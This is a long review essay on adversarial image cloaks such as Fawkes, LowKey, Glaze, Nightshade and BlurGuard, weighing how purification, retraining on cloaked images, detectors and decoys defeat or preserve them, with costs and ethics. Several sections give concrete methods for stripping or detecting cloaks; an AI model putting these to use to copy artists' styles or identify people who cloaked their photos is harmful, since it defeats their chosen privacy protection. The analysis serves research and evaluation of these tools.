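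This supports the Glaze team's point that cleaning replaces part of the artist's work, but how much it replaces depends on the purifier, and the cloak changes the work too. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues at 16/255, the average LPIPS distance between the cloaked pictures and the originals was 0.26 to 0.46, depending on the cloak. EditorClean reduced this distance for all six cloaks, to between 0.11 and 0.30. On average, then, the cleaned pictures were closer to the originals than the cloaked pictures their owners would have published. Those were strong cloaks on photographs, and a fainter cloak on a finely textured painting could give the opposite result.

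### Cloaks computed to survive cleaning

The obvious answer is to include the cleaning in the search, as Parlayıcı and colleagues did with face alignment. If g is a purifier and L is the quantity that the cloak should increase, the program looks for

the δ that maximises the average of L(g(x + δ)),

where the average runs over the purifier's random noise. The owner has to choose g in advance, though, and the other side can pick a different one later. The gradient is also a problem. JPEG's rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, and passing a gradient back through a long diffusion process takes a great deal of memory.

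Pleimling and colleagues tried to make UnGANable cloaks that survive cleaning. After each step of the search for a cloak, they cleaned the picture with a general image model and continued from the result. They tested 17 faces whose original cloaks they had been able to remove, and only about 17% of the new cloaks survived. The search stopped improving after four steps. A similar attempt with a tracing mark also failed. This is only weak evidence that the idea can't work, because the tests covered few pictures and cleaning between steps is a crude substitute for a gradient that accounts for the cleaning.

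Wang, Zheng and colleagues got much better results by computing the gradient through a short diffusion purifier that needs little compute. They were attacking an image classifier protected by various purifiers, much as someone cloaking a photograph would. With changes of at most 4/255, ordinary PGD fooled the classifier 6% of the time after DiffPure, and the new attack did so 64% of the time. The new attack also succeeded 58% to 96% of the time against seven other kinds of purifier that it had not used. When it computed the gradient through a simple averaging filter instead, it succeeded against DiffPure only 7% of the time.

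The result is encouraging for cloaks because it suggests that purifiers share weaknesses, so an image's owner may not need to guess which one will be used. But the attack had full access to the classifier behind the purifier, and any wrong label counted as success. An artist's cloak would have to survive an unknown purifier and then mislead an unknown generator.

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, instead try to make the cloak look natural to any purifier. They argue that an ideal purifier would search near the cloaked picture for the most probable natural image. This purifier can recover the original if the original is more probable than the cloaked picture, so a cloak is safe only if the cloaked picture is at least as probable as the original.

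Ordinary cloaks fail this test because they contain too much fine detail. In natural pictures, a pattern's power falls roughly as the inverse square of its frequency, so fine patterns are weak and a cloak that strengthens them stands out even when people can't see it. BlurGuard divides the picture into regions and blurs the cloak by a different amount in each. It sets the amounts to keep the cloaked picture's power at each frequency close to the original's, then optimises the cloak with that blur in place.

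To test it, Kim and colleagues cleaned 80 cloaked pictures with seven methods, including JPEG, DiffPure, GrIDPure and noisy upscaling. They edited each cleaned picture with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and, for each original, counted only the result from the method that weakened the cloak most. They measured protection with FID, which compares the features of two sets of pictures, in this case the edits of the cloaked pictures and the edits of the originals. A higher FID means the cloak disrupted the edits more.

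| Cloak | FID before cleaning | FID after the worst cleaning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 93% |
| SDS | 189 | 91 | 48% |
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38% |

Much of BlurGuard's roughly twofold advantage in the last column comes from its weaker effect before cleaning. After cleaning, its FID was only 10% higher than AdvDM's, though its cloak was less visible, with an average LPIPS of 0.21 compared with 0.30 to 0.36 for the others. BlurGuard in this table uses PhotoGuard's objective. With Mist's objective, its FID after cleaning was 138, a much clearer gain over Mist alone, but the cloak was nearly as visible as Mist's.

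Pleimling and colleagues also consider coarse patterns the most promising direction, based on a watermark called VINE that uses them. FLUX, a powerful generator, reduced VINE's detection rate only from 100% to 88%. But VINE had concentrated its changes near the edges of the picture, so a much simpler method, trimming less than 1% of the picture, cut detection to 7%.

Claims that a cloak survives cleaning therefore depend heavily on which cleaning methods its designers tried. *DIA* (2025), which presents a cloak against image editing, reports only minor losses after JPEG compression, cropping and resizing, and a filter called Adverse Cleaner, all of which are easy for a cloak to survive. Kim and colleagues tested BlurGuard against much stronger methods, but not against a general image model following a written instruction.

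## Does a cloak hold when the model is retrained or replaced?

Face cloaks have mostly failed when the model was retrained or replaced. By 2021, researchers had retrained a recogniser to ignore the cloaks of both Fawkes and LowKey, and had found newer recognisers on which one or both tools barely worked. The argument for cloaks on art is better, because if retraining only weakens a cloak, its effect can still show in a generator's images, but later results have undercut part of that argument.

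### A game in rounds

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes cloaking as a game between a user and a trainer, who builds the recogniser. In each round, the user publishes new photographs with the best cloak then available. The trainer copies them, then chooses a training method and which of the collected photographs to use. The user can use a better cloak on later photographs but can't change the ones the trainer already has.

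Suppose Alice uses a different cloak each year, and in the second year the trainer gets a model that resists the first cloak only.

| Year | Cloak on Alice's new photographs | Cloaks the model resists | Photographs that identify her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | None |
| 2 | B | A | Year 1 |
| 3 | C | A | Year 1 |

Even if cloaks B and C are perfect, the trainer can ignore the photographs that carry them and recognise Alice from her first-year photographs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there is no arms race, because a better cloak never restores the protection that an older one has lost. For Alice to stay unrecognised, every cloak she has ever used must defeat every model the trainer might later choose.

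A cloak's chance of still working falls with each new generation of models. If each generation had an independent 20% chance of resisting a given cloak, that cloak would have a 33% chance of lasting through five generations. Three different cloaks would have less than a 4% chance of all lasting that long.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that the order of moves is reversed when Alice alters the picture that somebody submits for matching, because the operator has to commit to a model first and she can adapt to it. But this helps only if the picture is matched soon after she cloaks it. A portrait posted without a name may be online for years before a stranger runs it through a search service, which may have changed its model by then. *Unlearnable Faces* adds that such a cloak does not stop anyone from training a recogniser on collected photographs.

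### What the argument assumes

The trainer has to keep old photographs, Alice's face has to stay recognisable, and newer models have to resist older cloaks.

A company that scrapes the web continuously can easily keep the photographs it collects. Alice can replace a photograph that nobody has copied yet, but she usually can't tell whether anyone has. A regulator could order a company to delete its copies, and the assumption that old photographs are kept would then no longer hold for that company.

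Faces change slowly enough that a recogniser trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise the same person at 30, according to earlier work cited by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. Artistic style is less stable. In Shan and colleagues' Glaze survey, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their career, and half of those artists were less concerned about the theft of their old styles.

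The assumption about newer models is harder to test because few face recognisers have a long public history, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used ordinary object classifiers instead. They computed adversarial examples on four networks that were among the best in 2015, allowing changes of up to 16/255, and tested them on 14 later networks. The attack cut accuracy from 76% to 8% on a network from December 2015, but only from 83% to 57% on a vision transformer from October 2020.

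Progress between those dates was uneven. One network from 2018 kept 49% accuracy under attack, while another from 2019 kept only 29%. A newer model therefore won't necessarily resist better, but the trainer can try several and use the most resistant one.

### Training a recogniser on cloaked faces

The cloaking tools Fawkes and LowKey are public, so a trainer who doesn't want to wait can run them on labelled photographs and have both a cloaked and an uncloaked version of each.

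Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this with photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, a different celebrity took the role of Alice. The researchers cloaked all her photographs in the database, using each tool's strongest setting, and used other, uncloaked photographs of her as queries. The system returned the name attached to the nearest stored picture. The researchers then averaged the results across the runs.

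With an extractor called WebFace, the system got 8% of queries wrong when Alice used no cloak. Cloaks raised this to between 55% and 77%, depending on the tool.

The researchers then cloaked photographs of 265 of the other celebrities. They added a final layer to WebFace that predicted which of the 265 people a picture showed, and trained the whole network on both the cloaked and uncloaked versions. Because both versions of a photograph had the same correct name, the network learned to ignore the cloak. After training, they removed the added layer and kept the extractor. Training took 500 steps of 32 pictures each, which is little computation by current standards.

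After this retraining, cloaks no longer protected Alice. The system made no more mistakes on people who had used a cloak than on the average person. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a review of the work in ICLR Blogposts, puts the error rate at 5% to 8% for everyone.

Training a model to resist cloaks is easier than ordinary adversarial training, where the attacker recomputes the attack as the model learns, because the cloak on a published photograph is fixed. The WebFace network came with the Fawkes software, and Shan and colleagues had already trained it adversarially on other faces. It seems to be the same network that the cloaks had defeated in the first test. If so, brief training on the cloaking tools' own output made it resist cloaks that it had failed to resist after the more general adversarial training.

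How the tracker builds the system affects how well cloaks work only until the feature extractor is retrained on cloaked examples. Before that, cloaks caused errors at least 93% of the time when the tracker added a final layer and trained only that, as in most of the original Fawkes tests. The error rate was 73% to 77% when the tracker looked up the nearest picture or trained the whole network. Retraining lowered all of these rates to about the rate for unprotected people. The retrained extractor also resisted cloaks on a second collection of pictures, showing 150 celebrities, without further training.

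In the Protego paper, Wang and colleagues accept that fine-tuning on protected faces may weaken their cloaks, but argue that this is impractical for a large search engine because someone would have to label the faces by hand. That argument doesn't apply to this experiment, because the trainer didn't need labels for cloaked photographs found online. A public collection of celebrity photographs already has names attached, and the cloaking tool can add the cloaks.

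A better defense might give each user's cloak a secret random element, so that a model trained on some people's cloaks would not learn to resist other people's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raise this possibility and call it an open problem. It would still not protect users from a trainer who waits for a newer model.

They also point out that a company could train a resistant model by accident. Some people have both cloaked and uncloaked photographs online under the same name, because they forgot to cloak a few or because friends posted others. A network trained on those photographs learns the same thing.

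### What happened at Microsoft

Something like this may have happened to Microsoft's Azure service. In the 2020 Fawkes trial, Azure failed to identify a co-author in any of 32 photographs. In January 2021, Janssen and Carton tested Azure again with Fawkes 0.3.1 (*An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, 2021). They uploaded 70 cloaked photographs of one of themselves and photographs of 40 other people, then tested Azure on 31 uncloaked photographs of the same person. It identified all 31 at every cloak strength.

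The cloaks did lower Azure's average confidence, from 96.6% when the uploaded photographs had no cloaks to 79.3% when they had the strongest ones, but they never changed the name it gave. Adding another 83 people, who might have included a closer wrong match, didn't change the result.

Later that month, according to Janssen and Carton, the Fawkes team announced that Microsoft had significantly changed Azure and seemed to have trained it against the released version of Fawkes. Wenger, one of the tool's developers, was less certain in the news article *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, saying, "We don't know what happened." The article suggests that Microsoft may have changed its algorithm, or that Azure may have been exposed to enough cloaked pictures to learn to recognise the people in them. The team soon released an update that worked on Azure again.

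The update did little to help people who had already posted photographs with the old cloak. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested a user who had cloaked half her photographs with Fawkes 0.3 and half with the newer Fawkes 1.0. Celeb1M, the extractor that the new version targets, misidentified her every time when all her photographs had the new cloak, but only 6% of the time with the mixture.

Nobody seems to have published a similar history for other companies. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that people could still download Fawkes in early 2026, but it was unclear whether other companies had learned to bypass it.

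### Moving to a different recogniser

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also tested recognisers whose developers had not tried to resist cloaks. The table shows where each tool still substantially increased errors.

| Extractor | Fawkes 0.3 | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | No | Yes | Yes |
| Celeb1M | No | Yes | Yes |
| MagFace | No | No | Yes |
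| CLIP, adapted to faces | No | No | No |

Fawkes 0.3 worked only against WebFace, the network it used as a surrogate. The other two tools worked well against established recognisers, but CLIP, released in January 2021, defeated both, and MagFace, released in March 2021, defeated Fawkes 1.0.

The experiment is less of a test against future models than it first appears, because the cloaks and the models came out at about the same time. The Fawkes team released version 1.0 in April 2021, a month after MagFace appeared, and LowKey came out in the same month as CLIP. The results show that cloaks can fail on recognisers built in a new way. The claim that they will fail on later recognisers depends on the reasoning about the game and the evidence from object classifiers.

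The CLIP result also took some work. Without changes, CLIP named 83% of uncloaked faces correctly. LowKey raised its error rate from 17% to 29%. When the researchers fine-tuned it on faces, its accuracy rose above 95%, but it lost most of its resistance to cloaks. They got the resistance back by averaging the weights of the two versions:

θ = 0.6 × θ_tuned + 0.4 × θ_CLIP.

LowKey doubled this blend's error rate, from about 8% on uncloaked faces to about 16%, but most searches still succeeded. A trainer who knew nothing about cloaks and chose the most accurate version would have picked the vulnerable one. Waiting for better models works more reliably for a trainer who tests them on cloaked pictures.

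More recent results confirm that new recognisers are not generally immune to cloaks. Wang and colleagues computed Protego's cloaks on a group of three recognisers and found that they also protected people against MagFace, which was not in the group. In the alignment tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, the best cloaks computed on older recognisers protected 84% of portraits against three modern ones. In both studies, however, the recognisers already existed when the researchers made the cloaks. The results therefore suggest that cloaking can protect photographs that nobody has posted yet, but they provide little evidence about whether photographs cloaked in 2020 are still protected.

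### Does a resistant model have to be less accurate?

In the Fawkes paper, Shan and colleagues raised protection against a very robust tracker from 64% to 100% by allowing a more visible cloak. They also expected robustness to reduce a tracker's accuracy on ordinary pictures, as hardening a network usually does. A company might not accept that loss of accuracy to catch the few people who use cloaks.

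The stronger cloak helps only if Alice chooses it before she posts. She can't see the tracker's model, and the tracker can train it further once her photographs are in the collection.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues dealt with the loss of accuracy by running two models. MagFace, the more accurate one, ranked the correct name first for 96.6% of uncloaked pictures. If a police officer will check the results, the system can return one name from MagFace and another from a cloak-resistant model. For uncloaked pictures, returning a second name from MagFace raised accuracy only to 96.8%, but taking the second name from the resistant model raised it much more, because the two models make different mistakes.

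An automatic system can instead use the resistant model only when MagFace finds no close match. This works because Fawkes and LowKey tend to push Alice's stored pictures away from all real faces, including her own. When a street camera then takes an uncloaked picture of her, MagFace finds no close match, and the system switches to the resistant model. With a threshold that sent fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures to the resistant model, the system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and still resisted cloaks. A user could try to design cloaks that leave a close but wrong match, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that the trainer would win that contest too.

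Their tests favour the trainer in that only one person at a time used a cloak and the photographs came from a tidy collection. But the faces were already aligned and of a fixed size, which favours the user because the cloaks didn't have to survive an unknown system's processing. The main measure also favours the user, since it counted only the first name returned and an investigator may be willing to look through 50.

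### Detecting cloaked photographs

A trainer can also look for cloaked photographs and leave them out. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small classifier on cloaked and uncloaked photographs of 25 people, then tested it on photographs of 20 other people. For both tools at full strength, it caught 99.8% of the cloaked photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were cloaked. At Fawkes's weakest setting, it still caught 98.4%.

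A detector trained on images cloaked with Fawkes caught 99.8% of those cloaked with LowKey, but one trained on LowKey images caught only 43.9% of Fawkes images. Images cloaked with a new tool might therefore escape detection until someone trains a detector on them.

Before they released Fawkes, Shan and colleagues tested whether cloaking could be detected by checking if a person's photographs lay unusually close to somebody else's in feature space or formed two separate clusters. Both signs revealed the cloaks at first. The user could hide the closeness by stopping the search before the features reached the target, and the clusters by choosing a target at an average distance. Neither change reduced protection in their tests. A detector that learns a tool's pixel patterns doesn't rely on either sign.

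Mistakes do little harm if a trainer only wants to discard cloaked pictures. The detector would be much less reliable for identifying people who use cloaks, a use that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention as a danger in itself. Half the pictures in their test were cloaked, and the detector wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the uncloaked ones. If only one photograph in a thousand were cloaked, the detector would correctly flag about 1,000 photographs in a million and wrongly flag about 2,000.

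### When some photographs have no cloak

Discarding cloaked pictures helps the trainer only if some uncloaked ones remain, and they usually do. In Shan and colleagues' tests, where the user and the trainer used the same feature extractor, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's photographs were uncloaked.

That tracker trained a classifier, which has to fit all the photographs under one name, whereas a system that looks up the nearest picture needs only one good match. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked photograph greatly reduced protection, even when all the user's other photographs were cloaked. Evtimov (2021), in *Disrupting Machine Learning*, likewise found that protection dropped drastically when people could alter only some of their stored pictures.

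Few people could meet this condition. If Alice has 100 photographs online and each has an independent 2% chance of being uncloaked, the chance that at least one is uncloaked is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

Shan and colleagues proposed a remedy in which a user opens a second account under another name. She fills it with decoys, which are pictures of somebody else, possibly computer-generated, cloaked so that their features resemble those of her real face. The tracker's classifier then learns two names for the part of feature space that contains her uncloaked photographs, and often assigns them the wrong one. With one decoy for each photograph she wanted to cover, protection stayed above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of her photographs were uncloaked. Doubling the number of decoys raised protection by 5.5 percentage points.

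Shan and colleagues computed those decoys on the tracker's own extractor. Because Alice wouldn't know which extractor the tracker used, they also designed decoys to work on four extractors at once. Average protection was then above 65% under the same condition. The method also assumes that the tracker doesn't connect the two accounts.

*FoggySight* (2020) has volunteers post photographs of themselves, cloaked to resemble the person who needs protection, so that these decoys crowd that person's real pictures out of the search results. The volunteers themselves gain little privacy. Evtimov, who helped design the scheme, found that it worked best when each decoy imitated a randomly chosen real photograph of the protected person. Imitating the average of that person's photographs was easier to coordinate and revealed less to the volunteers, but it hid the person less well.

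Decoys are also cloaked pictures, so they probably have the same weakness as other cloaks. An extractor that has learned to ignore cloaks would place a volunteer's photograph near the volunteer's own face, and the protected person's pictures would return to the top of the list.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also describe an even simpler option for the trainer, which is to use only photographs posted before the first cloaking tools came out. These contain no cloaks or decoys, and the faces in them will be useful for years. This option doesn't work for people who had no identifiable photographs online by then, including today's young children.

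### Why generators might be different

Shan and colleagues tried the same kind of retraining against Glaze. They cloaked a large number of historical artworks and trained the generator's feature extractor to give each cloaked work the same features as its original:

minimise ‖Φ(x_cloaked) − Φ(x_original)‖².

An extractor that produced only zeros would meet this requirement perfectly, so they also required that a decoder be able to rebuild the picture from the extractor's features. The training changed the feature space so much that they had to retrain the generator and decoder to match. They then used the retrained system to copy artists' styles from cloaked work. Artists still judged the protection successful in more than 88.7% of cases, compared with 93.3% without the retraining.

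Protection first fell as the retraining went on, then rose again. The false style faded from the imitations, but their quality also dropped, and the artists counted a bad picture as successful protection. Shan and colleagues also trained a separate extractor to remove the cloak's effect while keeping the original feature space, so that the generator needed no changes, but this failed too.

They argue that a face recognition system may still rank the right person first when a cloak is weakened, as Azure did, but any shift that remains in a generator still affects the style it copies.

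The argument about remaining shifts is sound, but much of the measured protection came from damage that the copier did to the generator, which a better method could avoid. Hönig and colleagues later found Glaze much less effective against a popular fine-tuning script, even though they had not adapted the script to defeat Glaze. Cleaning the pictures first also leaves the generator unchanged. The 88.7% therefore applies to one retraining procedure and is a poor guide to what a copier could do now.

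*CAT* (2025) proposes a form of retraining that doesn't need the original artworks. It trains a generator's encoder E and decoder D to reproduce the cloaked pictures themselves:

minimise ‖D(E(x̃)) − x̃‖².

The reasoning is that these cloaks work by distorting the latent, so an encoder and decoder that rebuild the cloaked picture accurately should have an accurate latent for it. Since the cloaked picture looks almost like the original, their latents should then be close. This isn't guaranteed, because a decoder that is also being trained could learn to rebuild the picture from a latent that is still distorted. But the method requires little from the copier, who already has the cloaked pictures.

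Cloaks have had mixed results when the copier switches to another generator. *DLADiff* (2025) computed cloaks for photographs of people on Stable Diffusion 2.1, then personalised version 1.5 on the cloaked photographs. The paper's own cloak survived the change much better than the earlier Mist and Anti-DreamBooth cloaks. With it, 7% of the generated pictures still contained a detectable face, compared with about 60% for the other two. But version 1.5 is older than 2.1, so this result doesn't show how well a cloak works against a later generator. On SDXL, which came later, most of the cloaks that Park and colleagues tried gave no protection.

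Researchers can also design cloaks for newer generators. Kim and colleagues computed BlurGuard for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and it did better than earlier methods on nearly every measure. As with faces, a newer cloak helps only with pictures the artist has not yet published.

Uncloaked work can matter for art too, because a copier can choose which pictures to train on. If an artist has 100 works online and has cloaked a quarter of them, a copier who needs about 20 pictures could take them all from the 75 uncloaked ones. Glaze's success rate was still 87.2% when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked, but that test assumed that the copier would train on the whole mixture.

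Shan and colleagues thought that copiers would struggle to tell which works were cloaked. They gave a detector 20 known originals by an artist and used it to flag works that didn't fit. It found fewer than 53% of the cloaked works, and more than a third of those it flagged were not cloaked. LightShed has since been far better at detecting cloaks. Often the copier needs only a work's posting date, because nothing posted before Glaze's release in March 2023 can carry its cloak.

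Shan and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves established artists exposed, since a copier can work entirely from their older pictures. Artists who are still producing a lot are less exposed. In the survey, more than 40% of artists who already had work online expected to increase the amount by over 25% within a year. If they cloaked all the new work, it would make up more than 20% of their online work by the end of the year.

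## Is a cloak worth applying if it can later be defeated?

A cloak is usually worth applying to a picture the owner would have posted anyway, if they can accept the time it takes and the visible change. It can do harm if it persuades someone to post a picture they would otherwise have kept offline. Neither side of the dispute has measured how often that happens.

### What critics and developers say

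Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that face cloaks give "a false sense of security". They worry that people who have kept their photographs offline will post them because they trust a cloak. If the cloak fails, these people will have less privacy than before.

Hönig and colleagues make the same argument about art. They add that cloaking degrades the published picture even when it fails. They also found that protection varied widely between artists, who had no way to check how exposed they were. PATINA can now predict this for some cloaking methods, but its developers did not test it on Glaze.

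The Glaze team summarised the critics' message as "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all", and disagreed. Hönig and colleagues had made a somewhat weaker claim, that an insecure tool can leave artists worse off if it makes them less careful. They also wrote that users of a widely publicised tool need very strong evidence that it works.

The Glaze team compares its tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them. The comparison works for pictures that an artist has not posted yet but is weaker for older ones. An update to a virus scanner protects everything on the computer. The team expects artists to cloak their posted pictures again when necessary, but that does not protect copies already saved.

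The developers of Fawkes also defend imperfect tools. Wenger and Shan accepted that some new recogniser would always be able to beat their latest cloak, but told the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, "We're increasing the costs for an attacker."

### Did the developers promise permanence?

The Glaze Project tells artists on its website that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and that a future algorithm could expose art they have already cloaked. The project hopes to protect artists until slower legal and regulatory efforts take hold.

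The early publicity for Fawkes was less careful. In August 2020, the University of Chicago's computer science department reported the developers' view that publishing cloaked photographs could eventually erase a person's online "footprint", leaving future models unable to recognise them. But in the same article, Wenger said the team had no illusions about solving every privacy violation.

Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's chief executive at the time, said the company could use Fawkes to make its own model better at handling altered photographs. Ben Zhao, one of the professors behind Fawkes, replied that this would fail because Clearview wouldn't know which photographs were cloaked. Less than a year later, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues got round this problem by training on photographs they had cloaked themselves.

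Shan also said that Fawkes would keep working as long as a person's cloaked photographs outnumbered their uncloaked ones. But in the team's tests, protection fell sharply even when cloaked photographs outnumbered uncloaked ones by more than five to one.

Wenger told the Chicago Maroon that media coverage had inflated expectations of Fawkes, and that people emailed the team to ask why it didn't solve all their problems.

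### Do people post more because they trust a cloak?

There is no direct evidence that cloaks lead people to post pictures they would otherwise withhold. Radiya-Dixit et al. and Hönig et al. describe this risk but give no data on what users posted. Most artists in the Glaze survey were willing to post a cloaked picture, but this doesn't show that they would have withheld an uncloaked one.

Cloaking could still plausibly lead people to post images they would otherwise have withheld, which is a risk if the cloak is later defeated. Shan advised people who already had many photographs of themselves online to release more, all cloaked, to raise the ratio of cloaked to uncloaked pictures. Anyone who did so gave later recognisers more pictures to learn from. UChicago News' *UChicago scientists develop new tool to protect artists from AI mimicry* quotes Shan as saying that most artists the team spoke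 to had already responded to image generators by taking down their art or posting only low-resolution copies. Some of them may have started posting normally again when Glaze came out. Shan also pointed out that withholding work damages artists' careers, because they get jobs by posting it.

A cloak can help one artist and hurt another. Suppose an illustrator would lose 40 units if their style were copied, and a cloak lowers the chance of this from 60% to 50%. Their expected loss falls from 24 to 20. If the illustrator gains 30 from posting, they would post with or without the cloak, and the cloak raises their net gain from 6 to 10.

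An illustrator who gains only 10 from posting should not post without a cloak, because posting would leave them 14 worse off on average. If they believe the cloak lowers the chance of copying to 5%, they will expect a net gain of 8 and post, but their real expected result is a loss of 10. Posting would make sense for them only if the cloak brought the real chance of copying below 25%.

### Do cloaks draw effort away from the law?

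Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that people need legislation rather than technical tools to protect them from face recognition. A related concern is that cloaks distract people from campaigning for new laws.

The most active artists and developers seem to combine cloaking with legal or policy efforts. ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work* describes artists using lawsuits, public calls for regulation and cloaking tools. The Glaze Project's 2023 slides list talks with the US Copyright Office and legislators. Wenger, quoted by UChicago CS, argues that regulation may help in the long run but companies will exploit loopholes, and that tools like Fawkes fill the gap. Kim and colleagues, who developed BlurGuard, also call for measures beyond cloaks, such as editing services that block unverified users.

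These examples come from people who were already campaigning or building tools, so they don't show whether ordinary users become less interested in a new law after downloading a cloak.

### What does removal cost?

Someone copying a single artist can remove the cloaks with little effort. Noisy upscaling uses public tools that existed before the cloaks it defeats. If cleaning took a minute per picture, 20 artworks would take 20 minutes, about as long as fine-tuning took in early 2023. The copier also has to realise that the pictures are cloaked and learn how to clean them, which may put off a casual copier but probably not someone who badly wants a particular style.

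A company that collects billions of pictures faces a larger bill, but it can avoid most of it by detecting the cloaked pictures first and cleaning only those. Suppose it has 3 billion pictures, 1% of them are cloaked, a graphics card costs $2 an hour, checking a picture takes 0.01 seconds, and cleaning one takes 10 seconds.

| Approach | Computing cost |
|---|---|
| Clean every picture | $16.7 million |
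| Check every picture and discard the cloaked ones | $17,000 |
| Check every picture and clean the cloaked ones | $183,000 |

These prices and times are illustrative, and the last two rows assume a perfect detector. But LightShed detects Nightshade almost perfectly, which suggests that checking images for a cloak first is realistic when the tool is known.

*New Nightshade Tool Makes Art into ‘Poison’ for Generative AI Image Engines* reports that Nightshade's developers want to attach "a small incremental price" to each picture taken without permission, so that licensing becomes a viable alternative. On the assumptions above, cleaning one picture costs about half a cent. If that were the only cost of using unlicensed work, a company would prefer a licence only if it cost less than half a cent. Nightshade therefore probably deters companies more through the damage from altered pictures they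 miss than through the cost of cleaning.

A face recognition company could run a cloak-resistant feature extractor as a backup, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did, instead of removing cloaks from its pictures. If both models needed the same amount of computing, ordinary queries would take less than 2% more computing in total. The company would also have to compute a second feature vector for every stored picture, which would cost another $17,000 for 3 billion pictures at a hundredth of a second each. This is a small obstacle for a company that knows about the cloaks, but one that ignores them may still fail to recognise some people.

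### Do scrapers clean or avoid cloaked pictures?

Some individuals who copy artists' work have tried to get around cloaks. The Glaze Project's 2023 slides have a section on "attempts to bypass Glaze in the wild", which includes an attempt to imitate a cloaked painting by the artist Karla Ortiz.

There is much less evidence about companies. Fawkes stopped working against Microsoft's Azure service in early 2021, but its developers never established why. Ton-That described something Clearview could do, but that doesn't show that the company did it. LightShed shows that a company could remove cloaks from art, but neither its developers nor the makers of Glaze have identified a company that does so, or one that avoids cloaked art. Companies have little reason to announce such practices, so their silence doesn't rule them out.

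Many artists would be satisfied if a company detected and discarded their cloaked images, since this would keep their work out of the training set even if the cloak never misled a model. *Data Leverage* (2020), a study of how the public can put pressure on technology companies, points out that deleting altered data has the same effect as a "data strike", in which people withhold their data. Deletion doesn't protect an artist from a copier who wants that artist's style in particular, or protect Alice from a face recognition company that still has an uncloaked photograph of her.

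### Can a cloak make an edit better?

Tang, Ayambem and colleagues found in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) that cloaks can make edits follow the written instruction more closely. They cloaked photographs with PhotoGuard and artworks with Mist or Glaze, then edited the cloaked and original versions with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

One test used more than 8,000 captioned photographs, and a language model wrote two new captions for each. One caption made modest changes, such as turning a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin into a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house. The other described something unrelated, such as two cats on a couch. In further tests, the requested change was a different artistic style.

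Two automatic scores, CLIP-S and PAC-S++, measured how well each edited picture matched its instruction. The table shows how often the edit of the cloaked picture matched the instruction at least as well as the edit of the original did.

| Cloak and edit | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, modest change of content | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| PhotoGuard, unrelated content | 61.5% | 67.8% |
| PhotoGuard, photograph to an art style | 77.5% | 68.4% |
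| Mist, artwork to another style | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Glaze, artwork to another style | 54.1% | 56.9% |

If cloaks made no difference, the figure would be about 50%, or slightly more because ties count. The results for Mist and Glaze are close to that, while PhotoGuard has a much clearer effect on style edits.

Tang and colleagues explain that the cloak makes the picture's latent noisier during editing, and the generator replaces noisy areas with content from the instruction. Random noise also improved the average match in the tests with new captions, which supports this explanation.

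An edited picture can match the instruction better even when the cloak worked, because both scores compare the picture only with the text. A picture of two cats on a couch would score well even if nothing remained of the original photograph, and PhotoGuard's designers count a result unrelated to the original as a success. The test with modest changes is more worrying for owners, because someone making such an edit probably wants to keep much of the photograph.

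The study also covered only one old generator and used no human judges. It did not test fine-tuning, so it provides little evidence about Glaze's main purpose. Still, it gives people a reason to test a cloak against the kind of edit they fear, because a failed cloak may be worse than no cloak.

### Could cloaks hide people from lawful identification?

In its August 2020 article, UChicago CS answered this objection by saying that Fawkes affects only models built from photographs taken without permission. It has no effect on a model built from legitimately obtained pictures, such as those that police hold. A custody photograph has no cloak because the police took it.

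However, some police forces also use systems built from scraped photographs. A working cloak would hinder their searches too, including searches for dangerous suspects. The developers' answer therefore depends on treating the scraped collection as illegitimate no matter who searches it.

The answer also doesn't cover cloaks on pictures submitted for matching. A fraudster could cloak their portrait on a dating profile, and a police search with that portrait might miss their custody photograph. Investigators could clean the portrait or try a more resistant recogniser, so the weaknesses in cloaks that expose ordinary users also limit this misuse.

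Nightshade raises a different ethical problem because it can spoil results for people who had no part in taking the artist's work. *Data Leverage* notes that harming a company by altering data generally involves deception and affects the company's other users, and it treats when this is acceptable as an open question.

### The tools in 2026

According to BGR, the developers of Fawkes last updated it in May 2022. By then it had more than 840,000 downloads, up from nearly 100,000 in August 2020. It has no phone version, so users must move each photo to a computer before posting it.

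BGR suggests testing Fawkes by uploading a cloaked photograph and its original to a chatbot and asking whether they show the same person. This test would reveal little about a face-search company's system, and it would give another company an uncloaked photograph.

Glaze is more recent. CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI 'style cloaking' tool Glaze 2.0* (2024) dates version 1.0 to June 2023 and the faster version 2.0 to April 2024. Version 2.1 followed in June 2024 and was still the newest version mentioned on the project's website in July 2026. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) reports more than 8.8 million combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade by June 2025. Downloads don't show how many people use the tools or how many pictures they have cloaked.

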